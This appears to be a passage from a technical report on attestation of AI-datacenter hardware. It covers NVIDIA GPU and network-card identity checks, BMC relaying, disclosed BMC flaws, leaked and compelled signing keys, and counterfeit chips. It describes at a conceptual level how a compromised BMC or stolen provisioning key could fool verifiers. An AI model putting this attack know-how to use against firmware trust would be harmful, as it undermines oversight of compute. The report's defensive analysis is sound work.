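NVIDIA documents attestation product by product, so the table below combines several machines. The GPU entries are for the H100, which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University examined in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network cards and the NVLink6 switch, which connects GPUs. The entries for the BMC, startup firmware and FPGA come from NVIDIA's documentation for the switch tray of a GB200 system, a separate unit with its own processor and BMC. "Not documented" means NVIDIA's documents for these products do not describe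 the feature, though the part may still have it.

| Part | Identity key | Signed measurements | Published reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (H100) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network card (ConnectX-7, 8 and 9, BlueField-3) | Yes, but not on every ConnectX-7 | Yes | Yes |
| Main processor (AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP) | Yes | Yes, including firmware version numbers | Customers set minimum versions |
| Main processor's startup firmware | Yes, in a separate chip | Yes | Not documented |
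| BMC | Yes, in a separate chip | Yes | Not documented |
| GPU-link switch | Yes | Yes | For some models, but not documented for NVLink6 |
| PCIe switch | Separate security chip on some GPU trays | Not documented | Not documented |
| Retimer | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Programmable logic: FPGA | Yes, in a separate chip | Yes | Not documented |
| Programmable logic: simpler chips (CPLDs) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
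| Power supplies and controllers | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

NVIDIA's *Version 1.0.0* firmware notes for the DGX H100 server list a Broadcom PCIe switch, an Astera Labs retimer, two CPLDs and a Delta power supply. On the motherboard, they name roots of trust only for the BMC and the BIOS. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* explains how an administrator can look up the firmware versions of the retimers, PCIe switches and power supplies. But malware in a BMC can display a false version number, as iLOBleed did. NVIDIA also lists firmware for a separate root of trust beside a PCIe switch on a GPU tray, but the listing does not establish that this chip answers attestation requests.

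A part can also support SPDM without proving its identity. According to Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation*, the controller on AMD's Alveo MA35D accelerator card answers requests for measurements, but its list of supported commands does not include those for requesting a certificate or issuing a challenge. To check a signature from this card, a verifier would have to get the card's public key some other way.

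### How an H100 proves its identity

NVIDIA designed its GPU attestation for *confidential computing*, in which a customer's program runs in an encrypted virtual machine, such as one protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Software in that virtual machine checks the GPU before sending it any data.

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, much as DICE does. Five certificates connect this key to NVIDIA.

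| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own stored copy | Starting point for trust in NVIDIA |
| Model | GPU driver | Links the provisioning authority to the root |
| Provisioner | GPU driver | Identifies the authority that certified this GPU |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this GPU |
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking reports |

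*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the check as follows:

1. The verifier collects the certificates. The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy, so a compromised driver cannot introduce a false root.
2. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records and identifies the GPU's driver and firmware versions.
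4. It downloads a *reference integrity manifest*, a signed file of approved measurements, for the driver and another for the GPU's firmware. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks against a stored root.
5. It compares the measurements with the approved values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

If every check succeeds, the customer can allow the GPU to start work. A regulator would need the signed report itself, generated in response to a nonce the regulator supplied, because an owner who controls the verifier could change the verifier's result.

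The researchers obtained the certificates and reports by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's software, but they could not inspect the closed firmware that produces the reports. NVIDIA has given differing accounts of which processor inside the GPU produces them, naming the Foundation Security Processor in a conference talk and SEC2 in its patents.

The GPU check also depends on the main processor. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine controls the software that configures the GPU and verifies its report. If an operator can forge the main processor's attestation, as Shen and Qin showed for AMD's Milan, a customer could trust a virtual machine that the operator controls, even if the GPU's own attestation is genuine.

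### NVIDIA as maker, certifier and verifier

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its identity and publishes the approved measurements. It also runs three online attestation services. One supplies the reference manifests, another reports whether certificates have been revoked, and the third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, can check a device for the customer.

Only the last service in the process above is optional. A customer or regulator can run its own verifier, which can catch a wrong verdict from NVIDIA's service. But that verifier still relies on NVIDIA to certify only genuine GPUs, approve only safe firmware and revoke compromised certificates. If NVIDIA issued reference values for harmful firmware, by mistake or under pressure, the independent verifier would accept that firmware too.

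Anyone can download NVIDIA's manifests. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, examined the service in April 2025. The service offered manifests for GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and NVSwitches. The ConnectX-7 manifest had five reference values, and NVIDIA had not documented what the first one meant for that card, though it had for BlueField-3. The manifest also identified the product only indirectly, which makes it harder for general-purpose software to select the right values.

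The certificate for the key that signs ConnectX-7 manifests is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039. If that key leaked, an attacker could approve altered firmware in NVIDIA's name until verifiers learned that the certificate had been revoked.

### Network cards and SPDM 1.1

NVIDIA's network cards use SPDM 1.1, which dates from 2020. NVIDIA (2025) lists support for certificates, challenges and signed measurements, with SHA-384 hashes and ECDSA P-384 signatures. It does not list the commands for starting a secure session. It also does not list support for fresh measurements, so a verifier should assume that the measurements may date from the card's last reset.

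A card limited to SPDM 1.1 lacks functions added in later versions, such as post-quantum signatures. Some cards may already support a newer version, since NVIDIA describes how the ConnectX-8's responses differ under SPDM 1.2 and later.

Within these limits, the ConnectX-8 reports measurements in 20 of the 51 entries in its measurement list, and the other 31 are reserved. The 20 in use include security version numbers, hashes of the card's firmware and of four sets of configuration data, and the status of *debug tokens*, which unlock special functions for testing or customer support. To match the reference manifest, a card must have no debug token in use and none applied since the last reset.

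The card reports the minimum firmware version it will accept, but the manifest has no value to compare it with, so a verifier worried about rollback has to set its own threshold.

Buyers also need to check the exact model. NVIDIA introduced this feature on the ConnectX-7 only for "secure NICs with production certificates installed". A BlueField card needs two checks because, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, one root of trust covers its Arm processors and network parts and another covers its own BMC. NVIDIA's NVLink6 switch can also attest, but it is missing from the company's list of networking devices with published manifests.

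### When the BMC relays the questions

An outside verifier checks parts of the GB200 switch tray through the BMC rather than communicating with them directly over SPDM. It logs in to the BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, and sends a nonce. The BMC passes the request to the security chip beside the part and returns the signed answer. Five such chips cover the BMC, the FPGA, the processor's startup firmware and two NVSwitches.

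The processor's TPM provides measurements of the operating system's boot loaders and some startup settings through the tray's main management network. NVIDIA does not make these measurements available through the BMC.

A compromised BMC cannot forge the other chips' signatures, but it can still mislead a careless verifier:

- It can leave a part out of the list of components. The verifier therefore needs its own record of what the tray should contain.
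- It can withhold an answer and blame a fault, so the verifier needs a rule for parts that do not respond.
- It can replay an old answer if it chooses the nonce. NVIDIA's switch software lets a user omit the nonce, in which case the BMC generates one.
- It can forward the question to a genuine part in another machine, which is a substitution attack.
- If the BMC also acts as the verifier, it can report that every part passed.

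The separate chip beside the BMC helps because it measures the firmware in both of the BMC's flash memories. An intruder who altered that firmware would change the measurement, but one who ran code only in the BMC's working memory would not.

### Two sets of BMC flaws

Attackers do break into BMCs. Several server makers use AMI's MegaRAC as their BMC firmware. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let a remote attacker bypass MegaRAC's login. The BMC could treat a request from the network as one from its own server.

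Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that an attacker could then control the server, alter its firmware, restart it endlessly or damage it with excessive voltage. A 2023 patch fixed a similar flaw, according to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, but the new one appeared later.

AMI released a patch on 11 March 2025. The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability* (2025) lists affected servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, and reports that there was no evidence of attacks at the time. Each server maker had to add AMI's patch to its own firmware, and owners had to take servers offline to install it. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, making it the first BMC flaw listed there. CISA's notice does not describe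 the attacks.

The Supermicro flaws let an intruder with administrator access to a BMC install altered firmware that remains after a restart. An uploaded firmware file contains a table listing the regions to include in the signature check. Supermicro's code did not check this table strictly enough, so an attacker could change it and alter the firmware without invalidating the signature.

Supermicro needed three rounds of patches:

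| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Supermicro discloses and patches the original flaw, which NVIDIA's security researchers had found |
| September 2025 | The security firm Binarly discloses a way around that patch and a similar flaw in other products |
| January 2026 | Supermicro releases new patches after Binarly bypasses the second round as well |

*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) found that one affected motherboard's root of trust checked only the boot loader at startup. An attacker could therefore change the BMC's operating system kernel without the root of trust detecting it. A verifier could have detected the change by comparing a measurement of the whole firmware image with a reference value.

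*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Supermicro's latest patches block the known attacks. They also prevent a return to older firmware, but only because the old files have a different layout, since Supermicro still uses the same signing keys. On one of the two motherboards Ivanov tested, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather than in a more protected environment, so an intruder with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass it.

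### A separate chip that questions the others

OpenPRoT, one of the projects that Mjolnir scanned, is firmware for a *platform root of trust*, a chip on the circuit board that can check the other components without relying on the BMC. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* describes how the firmware responds to an outside verifier's requests for information about the firmware itself. The firmware also sends SPDM requests to other components and can compare their responses with reference values locally.

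For example, the chip could request a network card's firmware hash at startup, find that the hash is not approved and report the card as untrusted. The server would not need an internet connection for this if the chip already had the reference values.

OpenPRoT may not work with every current part. OpenPRoT's *SPDM* sets version 1.2 as the minimum, so a chip that supports only the required versions would share no version with a card limited to SPDM 1.1. The document also requires support for SHA3-384 hashes but makes SHA-384, the only hash NVIDIA lists for its cards, optional. It requires fresh measurements, which NVIDIA's cards do not advertise. Plug-ins can help OpenPRoT interpret unfamiliar attestation formats, but they do not change which SPDM versions a card supports.

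The security of such a chip also depends on the hardware that runs OpenPRoT. The project assumes that the chip's boot ROM has no vulnerabilities and that nobody can extract secrets from its fuses. It leaves hardware makers to document how well their chips meet these assumptions.

### Checking devices before the server uses them

The main processor's startup firmware can also check devices. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for UEFI, the modern standard for this firmware. It first verifies the firmware. The firmware then authenticates each PCIe and USB device before setting it up, and each device authenticates the firmware in return. If a device fails, the firmware leaves it switched off and continues.

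The researchers tested the prototype on an emulated computer with three USB devices and five PCIe devices, including a GPU and a network card. The system refused to start altered or wrongly signed firmware. When they changed the expected certificate, the firmware rejected every device, including the drive that held the operating system, so the computer could not finish starting. An operator would need a way to recover from such an error.

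To measure the cost, the researchers started the computer 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it.

| Average per start | Without SPDM | With SPDM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10.2 billion | 11.5 billion | 13% |
| Processor cycles | 12.4 billion | 13.4 billion | 8% |

The extra cycles take 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the processor's speed. These figures cover only the emulated computer's processor, so they probably leave out the time a real card needs to sign its answers. A server with dozens of parts could take considerably longer, but even a minute's delay would matter little for a machine that runs for weeks.

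The protection ends when the operating system takes over, because the operating system could switch on a device that the firmware had rejected. All the emulated devices had the same certificate, so the test did not show whether the system could tell one genuine device from another. De Freitas and colleagues say they plan to build their own test hardware because no SPDM hardware is on sale. However, NVIDIA's documentation shows that its network cards already support the protocol.

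### What an unattested part can do to its neighbours

A GPU's attestation does not cover the retimers and switches that carry its data. A malicious retimer or switch could read or change that data without altering the GPU's measurements. Network cards and other devices can also read and write main memory directly, unless the processor restricts them.

On the H100, software encrypts data before it crosses the PCIe connection. The virtual machine places the encrypted data in shared memory, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. They derive the 44 keys for this traffic from one SPDM session. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the encryption protects the contents of commands to the GPU but not all the accompanying information. An attacker who controls the host might therefore be able to reorder, repeat or suppress commands. Transfer times can also reveal how much data is moving. The researchers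 could not fully examine the path for customers' own data and programs because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

Traffic between GPUs has a larger gap. When several H100s work together in NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, the links between them are left unencrypted for performance, so a compromised NVSwitch could read or alter the data they exchange even if every GPU had passed attestation. The researchers expected NVIDIA to encrypt these links in its next generation, Blackwell.

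PCIe links can be encrypted in hardware using Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). SPDM authenticates the device and helps set up the protected connection. Linux gained initial support for IDE in version 6.19, in February 2026. NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used the shared-memory method for both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell.

| Unattested part | Possible harm | Would link encryption prevent it? |
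|---|---|---|
| Retimer or PCIe switch | Reading or changing data | Yes, if the encryption runs all the way from processor to GPU |
| Retimer or PCIe switch | Dropping or delaying data | No |
| GPU-link switch | Reading or changing data between GPUs | Yes, where the links support it |
| Network card | Misusing data that the server sends it unencrypted | No |
| Power controller | Cutting or disturbing the power supply | No |
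| BMC | Restarting parts or installing other signed firmware | No |

The power controller deserves more attention than its simple job suggests. Buhren and colleagues had to attach equipment to carry out their voltage attack on an AMD processor. Malicious firmware in a power controller might be able to do something similar from inside the server, if it could control the voltage precisely enough.

An unattested retimer matters little when the goal is only to count GPUs, because it cannot produce a signature for an absent GPU. The BMC and the main processor matter more, because they can determine which GPU receives the attestation request.

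## Leaked, stolen and compelled signing keys

An attacker with the right private key can make altered firmware or an invented device look genuine without exploiting a flaw in a component. The harm depends on which key they have.

| Key | What a thief could do | What could still expose the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Sign altered firmware so that secure boot accepts it | The firmware's hash matches no reference value |
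| Provisioning authority's key | Certify a key on an ordinary computer as the identity of a new chip | The manufacturer's production records list no such chip |
| Reference-value key | Declare the hash of harmful firmware approved | Secure boot still rejects firmware without a valid signature |
| One device's key | Answer as that device | The same identity turns up in two places |

A thief with the firmware-signing key can get past secure boot, but not necessarily past attestation. If the measuring code is in ROM, it still hashes the altered firmware, and under DICE that firmware gets different keys. But a thief who also had the key that signs reference values could approve the new hash, and the altered firmware would pass both checks, so manufacturers have good reason to keep the two keys in separate systems.

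When attestation is used to count chips, the provisioning authority's key is the most dangerous one to lose, because a thief could use it to issue valid certificates for thousands of GPUs that exist only in software. Extracting secrets from real chips, as Shen and Qin did with AMD's Milan, gives an attacker only one identity per chip.

### NVIDIA's stolen certificates

In early 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ said it had stolen a terabyte of data from NVIDIA. According to TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware*, the group published the data after it and NVIDIA failed to agree on a ransom. The files included two certificates that NVIDIA's developers used to sign Windows drivers and programs.

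Attackers were signing malware with two leaked Nvidia certificates within days of the leak. Both certificates had expired, but ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports that Windows could still accept the malware because Windows' stricter rules applied only to certificates issued after 29 July 2015. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* says one leaked certificate has since been revoked, and that revocation happens only after someone notices malware and alerts Microsoft.

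These certificates were for Windows software, so a thief could not have used them to sign GPU firmware or certify a fake GPU. Still, intruders had reached signing keys inside the company that certifies most AI chips.

### Boot Guard keys in public files

Intel Boot Guard is a form of secure boot for a computer's startup firmware. Fuses hold a hash of the computer maker's public key. The maker uses the matching private key to authorise a second key, then uses the second key to sign a description of the approved firmware. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that both kinds of private key were in leaked files, so anyone with the files could sign firmware that affected computers would accept.

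Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, counted the products affected by three leaks.

| Leak | Private keys | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo's manufacturer LCFC, 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and one for a sensor controller | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
| MSI, 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys | 116 MSI products |
| MSI, 2023 | 27 keys for signing firmware images | 57 MSI products |
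| MSI, 2023 | One Intel OEM key | 14 products from several makers |
| Clevo, 2025 | Two Boot Guard keys | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

The MSI keys came from a ransomware attack, after which the attackers published 1.5 terabytes of data. In its 2023 analysis, Binarly counted 166 products with leaked Boot Guard keys rather than 116. All these figures count product models or firmware files, so the number of exposed machines is unknown. Binarly also checked the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code.

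Computer makers did not always know which keys their products contained. According to ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023), Supermicro's initial review found its products unaffected, but Binarly later listed Supermicro among the affected makers. Binarly had also found one leaked key in both Intel and Supermicro devices and suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers, although Intel had told ServeTheHome that each system manufacturer generates its own.

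Clevo, which makes laptops and firmware for other brands, accidentally included its private keys in a public firmware update. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) notes that some affected devices had received updates only a few months earlier. An attacker would still need a way to write to a computer's flash storage. CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) reports that Clevo had removed the update but announced no remedy. In October 2025, the centre still listed the status of 18 of the 25 notified vendors, including Gigabyte, as unknown.

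### PKfail and other test keys

UEFI Secure Boot is a later check, in which the startup firmware verifies the operating system's boot loader. A *platform key* controls which other keys the firmware trusts for this check. The firmware supplier AMI gave computer makers test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which they were supposed to replace before selling their machines. Many didn't, and the private half of one test key was on GitHub for about six months in 2023.

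Binarly disclosed the problem, PKfail, in July 2024. TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue* reports almost 900 affected products and 22 test keys, in firmware released from 2012 to 2024. Matrosov and Pagani said in an October 2025 talk that 10 per cent of the 80,000 firmware images they had examined used such keys. Of the 13,125 images that users submitted to Binarly's free checking service, 1,380 had untrusted keys. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) lists cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines among the affected devices.

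CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) reports that Fujitsu confirmed the problem also affected its data-centre servers. Supermicro said that its latest firmware fixes the problem, and Intel said that it no longer supported the products listed.

By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no firmware affected by PKfail among that year's releases. PKfail was easier to fix than the Boot Guard leaks because an update can replace a platform key. Machines that never receive the update remain exposed.

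Matrosov and Pagani also found a key labelled as a test key in the BMC firmware of some Supermicro servers. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it protected the key to the same standard as its production keys. The researchers accepted that the key had not leaked, but not that it was protected to that standard. In May 2025, the latest firmware for those servers was still partly signed with the test key.

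From its Zen 1 processors until at least Zen 4, AMD made the mistake of basing its microcode check on a key that the US standards institute NIST had printed as an example in a public document. Google's researchers used this key to forge valid microcode updates without needing a leak.

### Two failures of identity keys in 2026

The closest recent parallels to losing a device key or a provisioning authority's key come from outside the server industry. Keystone makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, and all of these devices used the same secret key to prove they were genuine. In October 2026, the company announced that an attacker had stolen this key through a flaw in a tool on its website. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) explains that the key is in memory that the factory can write only once. Keystone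 could not give existing devices a new key, so it decided to destroy its unsold stock.

Keystone told customers to trust a device that passed the check only if it had arrived before 20 October, the day the company discovered the intrusion. But Keystone did not say when the attacker first got in, so that date may be too late. If each device had its own key, stealing one key would have compromised only one device.

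eMudhra issues certificates for websites and software. In April 2025 its staff generated 16 signing keys in *hardware security modules* (HSMs), which sign data internally and are designed not to release their keys. They then used their own script to practise moving the keys to another manufacturer's HSMs. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that the script copied the private keys into an ordinary computer's memory and cut eight of them to a single byte.

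Those eight were elliptic-curve keys. In that system the public key is

*Q* = *d* × *G*,

where *d* is the private key, a very large number, and *G* is a fixed, public point on the curve. Anyone can read *Q* from a certificate, but *d* normally has far too many possible values to try. A single byte leaves only 255. The Hacker News worked out all eight private keys, and the smallest was 4.

The certificates passed automatic checks and two audit cycles because nobody tested the strength of the keys. eMudhra revoked the first eight authorities in October 2026. It revoked the other eight in November because it could not show that staff had handled those keys properly. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* warned that older devices and software could remain vulnerable unless updated.

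### When the key's hash is in fuses

A device that rejects a leaked firmware-signing key needs another key to trust. Boot Guard's fuses hold one hash that nobody can replace, so a product that relies on a leaked key remains exposed for as long as anyone uses it.

Setting more fuses would not help, because a fuse cannot change from 1 back to 0. Replacing one 384-bit hash with another would require that change in 96 bits on average. The chance that a random new hash would require none is (3/4)³⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸.

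Caliptra avoids this problem because the manufacturer can cancel one signing key with a fuse and switch to another. The CHIPS Alliance provides for four elliptic-curve keys and, for post-quantum signatures, either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. The manufacturer cannot add keys later, because the hash of the keys is fixed in the fuses. If an intruder stole all the keys, the manufacturer would have none left to switch to.

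To cancel a leaked key, someone also has to set a fuse in every chip already sold, and a deceptive owner who had obtained the key would not do so. However, Caliptra's ROM records which of the manufacturer's keys it used to check the firmware, so a verifier can reject any chip that used the leaked key, even if the owner has not set the fuse.

Blocking individual files is also slow. Secure Boot has a list of forbidden boot files, and CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) told administrators to add several more to theirs. Matrosov and Pagani found that for about six months, the UEFI Forum's copy of this list lacked entries that were in Microsoft's copy. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 boot loaders signed by Microsoft with decade-old flaws that attackers could exploit. The Hacker News'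 *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that intruders in Central Asian diplomatic networks used signed files that the computers' lists did not yet block.

### What a certificate status service can do

To check whether an identity certificate has been revoked, the verifier can send the certificate's serial number to an online status service, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA runs one that its GPU verifiers consult. The CHIPS Alliance recommends that makers of chips with Caliptra run one, but does not require it.

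Only the verifier has to be online, so a regulator could check a GPU in an isolated data centre if somebody carried its signed report out. A verifier inside the data centre would have to use a stored answer about whether a key is still valid, and that answer might predate the key's theft.

An owner who runs the verifier can skip the status check. An owner who only passes messages along can replay an old answer, so a regulator should contact the status service directly. Even then, its answer will reflect only thefts that someone has discovered and reported, and an owner who had secretly extracted a GPU's key would have no reason to report it.

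Revoking a provisioning authority causes a different problem. Suppose a thief copies the key of an authority that has certified 100,000 GPUs. If verifiers stop trusting the authority, all 100,000 genuine GPUs fail attestation. If they keep trusting it, they also accept any fake device the thief certifies. To tell the two apart, a verifier needs a list of the genuine GPUs' keys that was made before the theft and stored where the thief could not alter it. Checking the dates on certificates is not enough, because the thief can backdate them.

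### Orders to sign

A signing key can also be misused without leaving the manufacturer. A government might order the company to sign something, or the company might agree to do so. The signature would be genuine, and there would be no theft to discover.

In the best-known dispute over compelled signing, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to create and sign software that would make it easier for the FBI to guess the passcode of an iPhone used by a dead attacker. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. Apple refused, and in a later filing government lawyers suggested that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key. The government dropped the case in March after someone else helped it open the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

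In 2013 a US court forced the email provider Lavabit to surrender the private key that protected its users' connections, and its founder then closed the service. An appeals court upheld penalties in the case in 2014 without settling the main legal question.

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, the government can require a technology company to build a new capability, but not a "systemic weakness". China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Neither law mentions attestation, so whether either could compel a chip maker to certify a false device depends on how it is interpreted.

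A manufacturer can also cooperate secretly with a government. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and sold weakened encryption machines to other governments for decades.

No government is known to have had a chip maker sign false reference values or certify GPUs that do not exist, but suspicion alone can cause disputes. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and NVIDIA denied that there were any.

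An order to sign spying firmware would deceive a careful verifier only if it also covered the reference values, because otherwise the firmware's hash would not match them. NVIDIA controls both firmware signing and the reference values for its own GPUs, so a single order to the company could be enough.

### Ways to protect or divide a key

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Where it is in use |
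|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Somebody copies the key | Somebody with access signs the wrong thing | Certificate authorities, and Caliptra's design for provisioning |
| Owner co-signing | Theft or misuse of the manufacturer's firmware key | The owner is the attacker | Part of Caliptra's design |
| Independent endorsers | Later theft of the provisioning authority's key | False devices endorsed before anyone noticed | SPDM has slots for the extra certificates |
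| Threshold signatures | Theft or a legal order at one site | All the signers cooperate or are deceived | Cryptocurrency storage |
| Public logs | Secret signing | Harmful firmware that nobody examines | Website certificates and Apple's AI servers |

HSMs could have prevented several of the leaks, because the keys were stored in ordinary files. Matrosov and Pagani found some unencrypted and others protected by easily guessed passwords. But eMudhra said that its HSMs worked correctly and that the fault was in the script and procedures around them. An auditor therefore has to examine both the HSM and how staff back up and move keys. Caliptra's provisioning HSM is connected to the production line and signs large numbers of requests, so an intruder might not need to copy its key and could instead send it extra requests. An audit would reveal these only by comparing the certificates with the chips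 produced.

Caliptra's dual signing protects an honest owner if the manufacturer's key is stolen, but a deceptive owner who has the stolen key could add the required owner's signature. Purism, a computer maker, gives owners sole control of the boot keys. *No Central Signing Keys in PureBoot* presents this as immunity to leaks like PKfail. For a regulator, this would be worse than dual signing, because the party under suspicion would control all the boot keys.

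An independent endorser checks a device once and then issues its own certificate for it. The Open Compute Project is drafting a specification for this with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. A cloud operator would rely on the manufacturer's certificate when a card arrived, and on its own certificate afterwards. If a thief later stole the manufacturer's key, the operator could still trust the cards it had already endorsed. A regulator could likewise endorse GPUs at delivery. The draft still has empty sections and leaves revocation to other documents.

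Extra endorsers help only if the verifier requires all of them. Suppose three authorities each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their key in a given year, independently of one another. If a verifier accepts a certificate from any one of them, the chance that a thief can forge what it accepts is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If it requires certificates from all three, the chance is 0.01³, or one in a million. That second figure would be higher if the authorities used the same faulty software or answered to the same government.

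In a *threshold signature*, several parties each hold a share of one key and sign without ever putting it together. The simplest case uses RSA, in which a signature on a prepared hash *x* is *x*ᵈ mod *N*, where *d* is the private key and *N* is public. Two parties hold random-looking shares *d*₁ and *d*₂ that add up to *d*. Each raises *x* to the power of its own share, and multiplying the results gives

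*x*^(*d*₁) × *x*^(*d*₂) = *x*^(*d*₁ + *d*₂) = *x*ᵈ (mod *N*).

When several parties each hold a share of a signing key, they can jointly produce an ordinary signature, which existing chips could check without modification. Some versions need only some of the parties, such as three out of five, so losing one share does not stop all signing. If the shares were in different countries, one government could not compel a signature by itself, though it could block one if its share was necessary. Sharing a key this way requires more complicated methods for the elliptic-curve signatures that Caliptra uses.

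A *public log* is a list that anyone can read and that its operator can only add to. Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in such logs since 2018, so a certificate authority cannot secretly issue one that the browser will accept. Apple does the same for attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger AI models. An iPhone sends data only to a server whose software measurements are in a public log. If a government forced Apple to sign special software for these servers, the software's hash would have to appear in the log before iPhones would send data to a server running it.

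A GPU maker could log its reference values and device certificates the same way. Outsiders could then see an unexplained firmware release or a sudden batch of new identities. But they could not tell from a hash whether closed-source firmware was harmful, and they would need production figures to tell whether the new GPUs existed.

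## Counterfeit, relabelled and recycled chips

Many counterfeit chips are real chips with a false description, so counterfeiters rarely need a stolen signing key. Attestation is good at exposing false claims about a chip's manufacturer or model, but much worse at exposing those about its history.

### What a signed challenge reveals

Suppose a buyer orders new high-end GPUs and sends each one a fresh challenge.

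| What the seller delivers | Result of the challenge | What else the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A *clone*, which somebody else made to look like the original | Fails, because the manufacturer never certified its key | Nothing |
| A lower-grade chip *remarked* as a better one | Valid signature, but the certificate names another model | A record of the chip's grade, if the certificate gives only the model |
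| A *recycled* chip, used but sold as new | Passes | A sales record or a wear sensor |
| An *overproduced* chip, which a factory made beyond its order and sold privately | Fails if the chip has no certificate, but otherwise passes | A comparison of certificates with chips ordered |
| A genuine chip with a false label | Passes, and reveals what the chip is | Somebody to power it up and ask |

Remarking is profitable because manufacturers often sell one design at several grades, depending on how fast each chip runs or how many of its circuits work. A counterfeiter can sand off the marking and print a higher grade, but cannot change a signed certificate. But if the manufacturer certifies chips before testing them, the certificate cannot include the grade.

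The check also has to run somewhere the counterfeiter can't interfere with it. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the Justice Department, counterfeiters in China had altered older, cheaper Cisco models to look like new, expensive ones, and had added components to bypass Cisco's hardware authentication. An outside verifier with a fresh nonce would have been harder to bypass than that authentication, which ran inside the altered equipment.

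A recycled chip passes authentication because it is genuine. In early 2025 the German publisher Heise reported that shops were selling used Seagate Exos hard drives as new. Somebody had reset the drives' standard usage counters, but a second log still recorded thousands of hours of use. A challenge that only confirmed Seagate as the manufacturer would not have revealed the fraud. A recycled part is also worn, and a previous owner may have copied its secrets.

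### How common counterfeits are

The best-known counts come from the US defence industry and are old. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2010, 387 companies and organisations reported 3,868 counterfeit incidents for 2005 and 9,356 for 2008. In 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 suspected cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts.

These figures count only the counterfeits that people noticed and reported, and neither gives the share of all parts that were counterfeit. The rise to 2008 could mean that there were more counterfeits, that companies tested more parts, or both. A 2014 review by Ujjwal Guin and colleagues put recycled and remarked chips at more than 80 per cent of reported counterfeits, but that share has the same bias, since a good clone or a lightly used chip may never be noticed.

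Buying parts to test them avoids this problem, but the parts bought may not be representative. The US Government Accountability Office bought 16 military-grade parts online for a 2012 report, and none was legitimate. It had deliberately ordered rare and obsolete parts, and some with invented part numbers, so the result is not evidence about GPUs from an authorised dealer. None of these figures covers AI chips.

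### Records of sale and retirement

A buyer needs a chip's history to tell whether it has been recycled. The manufacturer could keep a register recording each chip's identity-key hash, serial number, model, grade, first buyer and sale date, and whether the chip has been retired. The buyer would challenge the chip, verify its identity key and look up that key in the register. If the entry showed a sale to another company two years earlier, the chip would not be new.

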